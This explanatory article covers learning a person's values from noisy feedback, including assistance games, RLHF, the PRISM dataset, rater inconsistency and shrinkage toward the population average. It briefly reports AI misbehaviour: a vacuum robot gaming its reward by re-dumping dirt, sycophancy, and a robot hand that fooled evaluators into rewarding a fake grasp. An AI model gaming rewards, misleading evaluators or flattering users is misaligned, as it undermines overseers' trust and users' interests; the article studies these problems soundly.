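# Learning a Person's Values from Noisy Answers: Over-Personalising, Under-Personalising and the Population Average as a Default

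## What does learning values from noisy answers mean?

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from evidence, instead of having a designer write the goal down in advance. The evidence can be a rating, a choice between two options, a correction or an answer to a direct question. Companies that build chatbots use a form of it in training, and their products increasingly adapt to individual users. The evidence is noisy because people answer in a hurry, misread an option, or feel differently the next morning. A system that follows every answer closely will act on mistakes and passing moods, while one that gives the answers too little weight will treat everyone as the average person.

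### Why infer a goal at all?

Writing down a goal correctly is harder than it sounds. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite an example from a textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will do what its program specifies, which may be a poor match for what people meant.

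Learning values from data might work better than specifying them by hand. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that nobody is likely to produce a good specification just by thinking hard, because small errors can have bad results, whereas machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses. A commenter objects that many different goals fit the same behaviour, so somebody still has to specify how behaviour relates to wants, and can get that wrong too. The essay's author largely agrees, and adds that an AI needs a good model of human mistakes to do better than people would do for themselves.

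In its formal version, a value learner has no single goal at the start. It has a pool of candidate utility functions (rules that give every outcome a number), each with a probability, and it picks the action with the highest expected value across the pool:

$$\text{value of an action} = \sum_{U} P(U \mid \text{evidence}) \times E[U \mid \text{action}]$$

The designer supplies the pool, the starting probabilities and an account of what counts as evidence. The evidence then shifts the probabilities.

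Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does.

Their toy case concerns office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it knows nothing about θ, every value is equally likely and the mean is ½. The expected value of 90 of either item is then 45, and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot should make the mixed batch. Now suppose the person is given the chance to make two items and makes two staples, which people do only when θ is below ⅓. The mean falls to ⅙ and the expected value of 90 staples rises to 75, so the robot should make staples. Hadfield-Menell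 and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, once learning is over, the robot's best policy is to act on the mean of its belief.

What a robot learns from a person depends on how reliable it assumes the person to be. An experiment with a simulated navigation task varied that assumption, from a person who acts at random to one who acts perfectly, and measured how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true goal. The loss was smallest between the two extremes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching. If it expects perfect behaviour, it can't tell which goal the person has, because many goals share the same best path. The people in this experiment were programs, so it can't establish the right setting for humans, but it does suggest that both extremes work badly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik,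 Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later gave a way to solve cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games without assuming that the person is rational.

### From answers to scores

A query is any request for evidence about a person's preferences. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 articles on human feedback for language models. The feedback included comparisons between outputs, ratings on a scale, written comments, edits, and demonstrations of an ideal answer. Some researchers instead use signals that people give without being asked, such as the sentiment or length of their replies.

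Comparisons became the standard. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers used these judgements to train what is now called a reward model, which scores each possible response (here, each clip), and then trained the agent to produce behaviour that scored highly. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks. The researchers describe their set-up as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

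Applied to language models, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now combine RLHF with other stages, including training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and use RLHF mostly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy for the true objective and says its training data is noisier than the data used for instruction tuning.

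The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either of two responses with equal scores. If the scores differ by 1, the person has a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scored response, and a gap of 3 raises this to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference in points to predict who wins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these chances, so a score has no meaning on its own. Newer reward models write a critique before they score, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) tests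 this approach alongside Bradley-Terry.

The formula already allows for noise by giving the worse option some chance of being picked, but that chance shrinks towards zero as the gap between the options grows. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The model therefore never predicts more than a 95% chance that the person picks the better option, however large the gap.

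Suppose a hundred people each compare the same two responses once, and 73 pick A. All hundred might lean mildly towards A but waver, or 73 might firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. The formula fits a score gap of 1 in both cases. If the dataset doesn't record who gave which answer, we can't tell from those hundred answers whether the split comes from noise or disagreement.

### One person as an average plus a difference

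It helps to write the parts separately. For person $i$ giving answer $j$:

$$\text{answer}_{ij} = \underbrace{\mu}_{\text{population average}} + \underbrace{d_i}_{\text{individual deviation}} + \underbrace{e_{ij}}_{\text{noise}}$$

The first two terms, $\mu + d_i$, add up to what the person wants. The population average, $\mu$, is the usual population default, meaning what a system assumes about someone before it has evidence specific to them. The individual deviation, $d_i$, is how far this person's preference lies from that average. Noise is the part of the answer that does not reflect what the person wants and would change if somebody asked again.

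*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth, because people judge under time pressure and ambiguity, two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Time pressure produces noise, which averages out over more answers. But if a labeller always rewards confident answers, even wrong ones, the error is consistent. Repeating the questions won't remove it, and it looks exactly like a preference.

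Some systems build the same split into their architecture. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a personalised model that has a learned set of numbers for each known user, plus a generic set that captures what the training users had in common. The model uses the generic set for new users. The period when a system knows little or nothing about a user is called the cold start.

The calculations later on use the example of an assistant that has to decide how much detail to put in its responses, on a scale from 0 (one line) to 100 (everything it has). Across the population, the preferred level averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of people want something between 40 and 60. When a user is asked for their preferred level, each answer includes noise with a standard deviation of 20. A new user gives four answers, which average 80.

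Taking the 80 at face value would place this user above all but about one person in 740, assuming preferences follow a bell curve, while staying at 50 would discard four answers that came out well above the average. The noise in a single answer is larger than the differences between people, which is a reason not to move far from 50, but four answers are stronger evidence than one. The section on how far an AI should move from the average gives the calculation.

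### Two ways to get it wrong

Over-personalising means adapting to a user more than the evidence, the context or the proper limits of deference justify. Under-personalising means staying closer to the population default than the evidence about the user justifies, or failing to gather that evidence. Whether a system does either depends on the information available to it, not on what the user actually wants. If the new user really does want a level of 85, an assistant that started there before hearing any answers was right only by luck, and the same policy would serve most other users badly.

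Over-personalising takes three forms, and they need different remedies.

Fitting noise is the statistical form of over-personalising. For example, a user taps 95 once, late at night, and the assistant writes long responses from then on. Collecting more answers from the user helps, as does giving each one less weight.

An assistant can also apply a real preference where it is irrelevant. For example, it might give a long answer when someone who likes long explanations of history asks which platform a train leaves from. More data about the preference will not help, because the assistant may already have estimated it perfectly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes an assistant whose stored memories lead it to recommend fast music tracks even when these conflict with what the user needs at that moment, and finds this kind of error widespread.

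The remaining form is deferring to the user when the answer should depend on the truth or on other people's interests. A user may sincerely want to hear that a business plan is sound, but that doesn't affect whether it is. Sycophancy, which means sacrificing accuracy or good judgement to agree with or flatter a user, is an example of this and is discussed separately later.

Recent work uses "over-personalisation" more narrowly. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants with long-term memory for three kinds of over-personalisation, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) lists as irrelevant personalisation, repetition and sycophancy. None of these is fitting noise, so a good result on such a benchmark would be weak evidence that an assistant hadn't concluded too much from a handful of ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also treats the use of memory as a preference to learn, by asking users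 which responses they prefer when memory plays a larger or smaller part.

Under-personalising also has three forms. The plainest is ignoring evidence: the assistant has the four answers and stays at 50 anyway.

More often the model cannot represent differences between people, because it is a pooled model, trained on everyone's feedback together with no record of who gave which answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that standard Bradley-Terry reward learning can then behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for trading one person's wishes against another's that nobody openly chose. Collecting ten times as much feedback would not change this. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) instead fits a separate Bradley-Terry model for each user. This keeps every difference, but each model has only one person's answers to learn from, so it is more likely to fit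 noise.

A system may also never ask the person anything. Without evidence, its estimate stays at the default, even if its calculations are correct and its model is flexible enough to represent anyone. Users may object to questions less than designers fear. In the survey part of *PRISM-X*, people viewed methods that ask for preferences explicitly more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

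The two errors can occur together. An assistant might mention a user's dog in every reply while ignoring four separate requests for shorter answers.

### The PRISM dataset

Testing any of this requires a dataset that records who gave each piece of feedback, and most do not. The main exception is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Several later experiments use it. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, including UK and US samples matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity.

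Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how an AI should behave. They then held conversations with 21 language models about anything they liked, their values, or a topic that divides their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface stored the rating as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to one person's pseudonymous ID and survey profile.

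People in PRISM disagree far more on some questions than on others. Most rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. The average rating for whether an AI should reflect their own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Unlike the 10 in the example above, which measured only the spread of real preferences, this 26 also includes noise in people's answers. Each person answered the question once, so we can't tell from the survey alone how much of the 26 is noise.

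People also disagreed in which model they chose. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of coming top in an opening round. Differences persisted among participants who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, so people didn't disagree only because they raised different topics.

Every experiment built on the ratings inherits their weaknesses. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider is more demanding than a simple choice, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. The models were told to answer in 50 words or fewer, so PRISM is of little use for studying how much detail people want. Its great advantage is that the same participants can be studied again. Two years later,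 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X*.

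## Can an AI tell a mistake from an unusual preference?

The new user in the earlier example gave four answers that averaged 80, when most people want a level of detail near 50. The user may want unusually detailed responses, or may have answered carelessly or misread the scale. Asking again will expose many careless answers. But no amount of observation can fully separate a person's errors from their preferences, because the same choices fit many combinations of the two. So an AI also needs assumptions about the mistakes people make, and assumptions that suit most people can be wrong for an unusual person.

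### How often do people contradict themselves?

The obvious check is to put the same question to the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in two datasets of human feedback. They argue that many of the answers developers use in RLHF don't reflect real preferences, and they sort answers into four types:

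- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds because the task demands it. One person in PRISM rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One participant gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
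- A measurement artefact comes from the task, for example from a confusing scale or a hasty reading. One participant gave both 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, and should stay much the same over time and across different wordings.

Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix tasks that produce artefacts. Only genuine preferences are a good reason to personalise.

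Consistent answers can mislead too. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, but their disagreement would look like a difference in values when they were answering different questions.

The researchers measured inconsistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

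| Dataset | Similar pairs | 15 or more points apart | Median person's own rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% | 16.3 points |

The 20% for PRISM is doubtful. In a robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity cutoff, the researchers found 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the higher rate fits the rest of the table better. If only 136 of the 683 pairs were 15 or more points apart, those pairs would need an average gap of about 63 points to produce the overall average of 23.7, even if every other pair differed by 14. But the 44 pairs that the researchers examined most closely had an average gap of 35.

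Both percentages include pairs in which the prompts match but the responses differ, so neither is a true retest rate. A PRISM participant who gave 80 to one model's answer and 40 to another's was doing what the task asked. With four answers to the opening message in each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations, there would be about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same message, so such pairs may well make up most of the 43,933. Of the 136 flagged pairs in the smaller count, only 65 had identical responses, and in 44 of those both responses came from the same model.

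Those 44 cases are the closest thing to a real retest. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. But they selected the cases for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical items received similar scores, so we can't calculate a rate of inconsistency. Identical text may also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation. For example, a reply to "thank you" might deserve a different score after good advice than after bad.

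PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, only seven pairs of similar ones. The researchers judged that four of the pairs differ in ways that should change the rating, such as how graphic the requested content was. The other three pairs differ only in wording, and there are 281 cases where one person rated both prompts in a pair. The person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. These figures are the better estimate of how much wording matters, although they rest on three pairs and one researcher's judgement that the prompts in each pair were equivalent.

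Two of the three pairs of wordings show different problems. The two wordings of a question about finding weaknesses in software had nearly the same average rating (48 and 49), but only because individual changes cancelled out, and 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points. The average rating for a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed. Collecting more ratings of either wording would not remove that gap. Part of it may be reasonable, since one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other doesn't.

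Someone with a stable preference can also fail a 15-point test. In the detail example, each answer includes noise with a standard deviation of 20, so the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 28. Roughly 60% of repeated pairs would then be at least 15 points apart, even if the level the person wants never changed. Averaging four answers would still cut the noise to a standard deviation of 10.

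### Whose ratings get thrown out?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent people from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis uses a different definition of inconsistency, and nobody in it rates anything twice, so it doesn't show that the people removed were making mistakes. The result would be alarming if they were.

The researchers grouped prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each person, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme and divided this by how much they varied within random groups of the same number of prompts. Someone who rates every privacy prompt near 70 and every self-harm prompt near 95 gets a low ratio and counts as consistent. The researchers interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but someone who thinks that some privacy requests are harmless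 and others are serious may also get a ratio near 1, and might still give exactly the same ratings next week.

People with below-median ratios rated prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than people with above-median ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. But permissive people may simply judge case by case, and removing them would then discard a minority view.

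The size of the effect is hard to check because the paper doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from its simulation results. With panels of five, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The researchers also say nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model. The finding is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the result, but it does little to show that the excluded ratings were errors.

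### Answers based on a false belief

People can also give sincere and consistent feedback on something that never happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators who watched a video of it believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their praise rewarded the wrong behaviour. Showing them the video again would probably not have helped, since it would have looked the same.

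Lang and Forré propose crediting feedback to what the person believed the AI did. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, so that

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_k (\text{amount of feature } k \text{ the person believes is present}) \times (\text{value of } k \text{ to the person})$$

One of their examples concerns code. To put numbers on it, suppose an evaluator values working code at +5 and a security hole at −10. She reviews a program that works but has a hole she doesn't notice, and she scores it +5. If a system has detected the hole and assumes she saw it too, it will infer that she doesn't mind security holes. If the system accounts for the fact that she missed it, her score is no evidence of how she values holes. She then reviews a second working program, notices its hole and scores it −5. From the two scores, the system can infer that a hole she notices lowers her score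 by 10 points.

Lang and Forré prove that a system can recover the person's values exactly if it knows what the person believes and if those beliefs cover enough combinations of features. The beliefs are hard to know. They suggest that large AI models could approximate them, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea on people.

People's beliefs about what an AI can do can also change their answers. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both drove legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither.

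People who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious chooser 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used 138 of the 259 participants, and only answers they felt extremely confident about, so it may not describe how people answer when they are less sure.

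Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups probably cared about speed equally but trusted the car differently. A system that learned from their choices might still infer that one group valued speed less. If the car later improved, that inferred preference for caution would be out of date, even though nobody's values had changed.

### Is an unusual person unreliable?

Developers often collect several people's judgements of the same pair of responses, and some methods estimate how much to trust each person. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose one such method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They object that standard training gives a 3-to-2 vote the same weight as a unanimous one.

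Huang and colleagues' method assumes that every comparison has a hidden true answer: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. It starts with a guess at the true answers and estimates how often each person gives each answer when a particular one is true. It then uses those error patterns to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. A person's reliability score is their accuracy averaged over the three possible true answers. Training gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agree. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

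Suppose four of five people prefer longer responses and the fifth always prefers shorter ones. The method infers the true answers mainly from the four, so the fifth person gets a low score despite being consistent. The error patterns make this worse, because they turn the fifth person's votes into evidence for the majority's preference. If that person goes against the inferred truth nine times out of ten, each of their votes for a short response multiplies the odds that the long one is truly better by nine.

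Huang and colleagues say that the hidden answer is a statistical device for combining votes, and that they don't mean to force a single correct answer on people. Combining votes this way is reasonable when raters differ mostly in how careful they are and the aim is one model for everybody. For personalisation, it would remove the differences a system needs to learn. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones avoids this problem, because a careless person tends to disagree with themselves as well as with others, while a person with unusual tastes may disagree only with others.

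### Noise can look like a weak preference

Even when we know that an answer reflects something real, choices alone don't reveal how strongly the person feels. Researchers often add a rationality factor, $b$, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If $b$ is 0, the person chooses at random, and as $b$ grows, they pick the better option more reliably. The formula multiplies $b$ by the score gap, so the probability depends only on the product. A person picks A 73% of the time with $b = 1$ and a gap of 1, and also with $b = 0.5$ and a gap of 2. So a careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can choose A equally often. Asking a thousand times would measure the 73% more precisely but wouldn't reveal which person was answering.

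If an assistant only has to choose between A and B for one person, this does no harm, because A is better either way. It matters when the assistant compares one question with another. Say a user picks the friendlier of two emails 73% of the time, and the safer of two contracts 73% of the time. Contracts are harder to judge, so $b$ might be 1 for the emails and 0.5 for the contracts. In that case the user cares twice as much about the contracts, but an assistant that uses the same $b$ for both will treat them as equally important when deciding where to spend effort.

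It also matters when people have to share a result. Suppose Ana chooses report A 73% of the time, with a $b$ of 0.5 and a gap of 2, while Ben chooses report B 73% of the time, with a $b$ of 1 and a gap of 1. A system that sets $b$ to 1 for both will score the reports as tied. If their scores are comparable at all, report A is better overall, because Ana gains 2 and Ben loses 1. The system gives Ana's wishes less weight because she makes more mistakes.

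### Why more observation doesn't settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward function, which captures what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An AI observes only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

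For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. Their proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Suppose a user always asks for a detail level of 80. Here are some explanations that fit perfectly:

- The user wants 80 and reports it accurately.
- The user wants 50 and always exaggerates by 30.
- The user wants 20 and reads the scale backwards.
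- The user doesn't care and types 80 out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour can't help. The AI also can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy, because whatever it does, there is a set of wants that fits the person's behaviour and makes the AI's loss at least half the worst loss possible.

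When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for working out what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. A realistic description has to include both human goals and a long list of human biases. It's shorter to say that the person wants to do exactly what they do, or that they want nothing and just behave this way, but neither description is useful for helping them.

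Every realistic explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. It reverses everything the person wants and assumes that they pursue the opposite of their wants, which takes a program of almost the same length. In the formula above, for example, if $b = -1$ and the gap is −1, the person still picks A 73% of the time but now prefers B. Program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as semi-formal, holds for what they call reasonable languages.

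Designers already assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, so nobody builds an assistant that seriously considers whether its users want the opposite of everything they ask for. Armstrong and Mindermann accept assumptions like this one, which they call normative assumptions, but argue that an AI can't learn them from behaviour, so somebody has to supply them. One possible source is human judgement. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share many of the assumptions an AI would need.

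This solution is likely to work worst for unusual people. If its assumptions come from what ordinary people find understandable, a preference they don't understand will look like an error. Ghafouri and colleagues relied on this kind of judgement when they classified ratings of greetings as non-attitudes, partly because they could think of no reason to care about such an exchange. That seems right for someone who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100, but it would be wrong for someone who rates every such greeting 10 because they dislike cheerful machines.

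The assumption can be correct on average and still be wrong about a particular person. Suppose the detail slider starts at 80, and 1 user in 100 never moves it. Only about 1 person in 740 wants a level of 80 or more, based on the figures given earlier. Among users who answer 80 four times in a row, those who left the slider alone therefore outnumber those who want 80 or more by at least seven to one. An assistant that ignores these answers will usually be right, but it will be wrong about nearly everyone who does want long responses, and they can't correct it by giving the same answer a fifth time.

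### What kinds of evidence help?

Moving the slider's starting point to 20 would help. Someone who never touches it would then answer 20, while someone who wants 80 would drag it up to 80. The test still assumes that people who move a slider do so on purpose, but this is much weaker than the assumption that nobody wants long responses.

Asking the same question twice can help show whether a split comes from people wavering or from people disagreeing with each other. Suppose researchers repeat the question to the hundred people who split 73 to 27 in the earlier example. People with firm views will give the same answer both times. If everyone has an independent 73% chance of picking A each time, only about 61% will repeat their first answer.

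Retests are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Longer gaps also show whether preferences last. But repetition only catches errors that vary, so it would miss someone who reads the scale backwards every time.

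Comparing different kinds of feedback can expose some of these consistent errors, because an error in one kind may not affect another. For example, leaving a slider at its starting point wouldn't cause someone to delete three paragraphs. If a user sets the detail level to 80 and then cuts every response in half before using it, either the setting or the editing is misleading, and the assistant could ask which.

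A system that combines several kinds of feedback needs an estimate of how noisy each kind is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether measuring the rationality factor helps, compared with assuming a value. They used demonstrations, comparisons and a stop button in simulated navigation tasks. Before learning an unknown goal, the system gave the simulated person four known goals and collected five pieces of feedback on each. Because the goals were known, the system could check the person's answers and estimate how often they were wrong.

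When the feedback was very noisy, estimating $b$ this way worked much better than setting it to 1, and almost as well as knowing the true value. Ghosal and colleagues also report that estimating $b$ helped when people had systematic biases, both in simulation and in a study with real participants. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were good at the task, but less informative when people made many mistakes.

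Calibration avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by adding the assumption that people pursue a goal they are given in the same way as they pursue their own. This assumption might fail. For example, a chatbot could ask a user to pick the shorter of two responses and count the user's mistakes, but someone who makes none may still choose badly between two contracts.

### Is it safer to assume too much rationality or too little?

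The navigation experiment described earlier showed that a robot learns badly if it assumes either random or perfect behaviour. In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, overestimating people's rationality did more damage than underestimating it.

The reason is that a single mistake can lead the system to reject the person's true goal. Suppose a person accidentally picks an option that is 2 points worse for them. With $b = 0.5$, the chance of this is 27%, so the system will still consider their true goal plausible. With $b = 3$, the chance is about 1 in 400, and the system will almost certainly settle on another goal that makes the mistake look deliberate. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone makes a mistake, the probability of their choice under their true goal falls exponentially as the assumed rationality rises. If the person never makes mistakes, assuming too little rationality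 still leaves their true goal among the best explanations, though the system is less confident than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

That advice needs care in personalisation. The argument for it assumes that the system starts by treating all goals as equally likely, whereas a personalised assistant usually starts from the population average. If the assistant also assumes that people's answers are very noisy, it will dismiss real evidence that someone is different as noise.

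Say 90% of users prefer A by 2 points and 10% prefer B by 2 points. A new user picks B three times. If the assistant correctly sets $b$ to 1, it should be about 98% confident that this user prefers B. If it sets $b$ to 0.25, it will be only 33% confident and will keep supplying A. Setting $b$ too low therefore leads to under-personalising, which mainly harms people far from the average, while setting it too high leads to over-personalising.

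### Should an AI follow an order it thinks is a mistake?

An AI that thinks someone has made a mistake has to decide whether to do as they say or act on what it believes they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) analyses this choice for a robot that receives orders from a person and uses them to infer the person's preferences. A robot that always obeys will carry out every mistaken order. If the robot has a perfect model of the person, it can always do better than blind obedience, because it can recognise when an order conflicts with what the person wants.

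Real models are imperfect, and whether a robot obeys too much or too little depends on what is wrong with its model. It obeys too little when the model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, an assistant might represent users only by how much detail and formality they like, with no way to record that someone uses a screen reader. When this user asks for plain text without tables, the request fits nothing in the model and looks like an error, so the assistant may override it. An unusual person is especially likely to have reasons that a designer didn't think to include.

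Adding irrelevant features has the opposite effect and makes the robot more obedient. The extra features give it more possible explanations for any order, so it is slower to conclude that the person is wrong. In the analysis, such a robot still did better than one that obeyed blindly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* therefore recommends a more complex model if designers want the robot to err on the side of obedience.

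The analysis also suggests a way for a robot to notice that its model is too simple. If the robot chooses the preferences that best explain the orders it has received, it should nearly always obey the first one, because that order is the only evidence it has. If it would reject the first order, its model probably can't represent the person's reasons for giving it, and the robot should become more obedient. The assistant with the screen-reader user would then send plain text even though it can't work out why anyone would want it.

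## How far should an AI move from the average toward one person?

The new user's four answers average 80, and the population average is 50. Suppose the assistant has ruled out a misread scale and a slider left at its starting point. The answers are still noisy, so it has to choose an estimate between 50 and 80. The usual method is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate about one person toward the population average, more strongly when the evidence about them is weak. Here shrinkage gives an estimate of 65.

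### Deriving the rule

The assistant blends the user's own average with the population average:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own average} + (1-w) \times \text{population average}$$

If $w$ is 0, the assistant ignores the user's answers, and if $w$ is 1, it takes them at face value. To find the best value in between, split the error of the blend into two parts:

$$\text{error} = w\,(\text{own average} - \text{true level}) + (1-w)\,(\text{population average} - \text{true level})$$

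The first bracket is the noise that remains after averaging the user's answers. Call its variance $V$. The second bracket is the distance between this user and the average person, and its variance across the population is $T$. If the noise has nothing to do with what people want, the two parts are unrelated and

$$\text{expected squared error} = w^2V + (1-w)^2T$$

Raising $w$ lets in more noise, but it removes some of the error that comes from treating the user as average. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means $wV = (1-w)T$, so

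$$w = \frac{T}{T+V}$$

In the detail example, $T$ is $10^2 = 100$. The noise variance of one answer is $20^2 = 400$, and averaging $n$ answers cuts it to $400/n$. The weight is therefore

$$w = \frac{100}{100 + 400/n} = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

With four answers, $w$ is ½, so the estimate is 65, halfway between 50 and 80. The population average has the same influence as four extra answers of 50, because four 80s and four 50s also average 65.

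This table shows how the estimate and the expected squared errors change as the user gives more answers, if those answers keep averaging 80.

| Answers | Weight on own average | Estimate | Error of the default | Error of own average | Error of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 56 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 74 | 100 | 25 | 20 |
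| 36 | 0.9 | 77 | 100 | 11 | 10 |

After one answer, an assistant that relies only on that answer has four times the error of one that ignores it and uses the population average. After four answers, the two methods have the same error, and blending them halves it. By 36 answers, the population average hardly matters.

If preferences and noise both follow bell curves, the assistant can also calculate how uncertain its estimate is. After four answers, the standard deviation is about 7, so there is roughly a 95% chance that the user wants something between 51 and 79. The average of the user's own answers, 80, is just outside that range.

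### Four answers from one evening

The weight $n/(n+4)$ assumes that the noise in each answer is independent. If a person types four answers in one sitting, tiredness may skew them all in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove that error.

Suppose half of the noise variance comes from the user's mood that evening and half varies independently with each answer. The variance of the four-answer average is then $200 + 200/4 = 250$ instead of 100. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and the estimate falls from 65 to 59. Even if the user gave a thousand answers that evening, all averaging 80, the estimate would never pass 60. Four answers from four different days would justify an estimate of 65, so an assistant that counts answers without checking when they were given will over-personalise.

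Estimating $T$ has a similar problem. If some people consistently misread the scale, the assistant will overestimate $T$ and give everyone's answers too much weight.

### Who loses?

The errors in the table are averages over the whole population. For one person whose true level is $d$ points from the average, the expected squared error of the blend is

$$w^2V + (1-w)^2d^2$$

With four answers this is $25 + d^2/4$.

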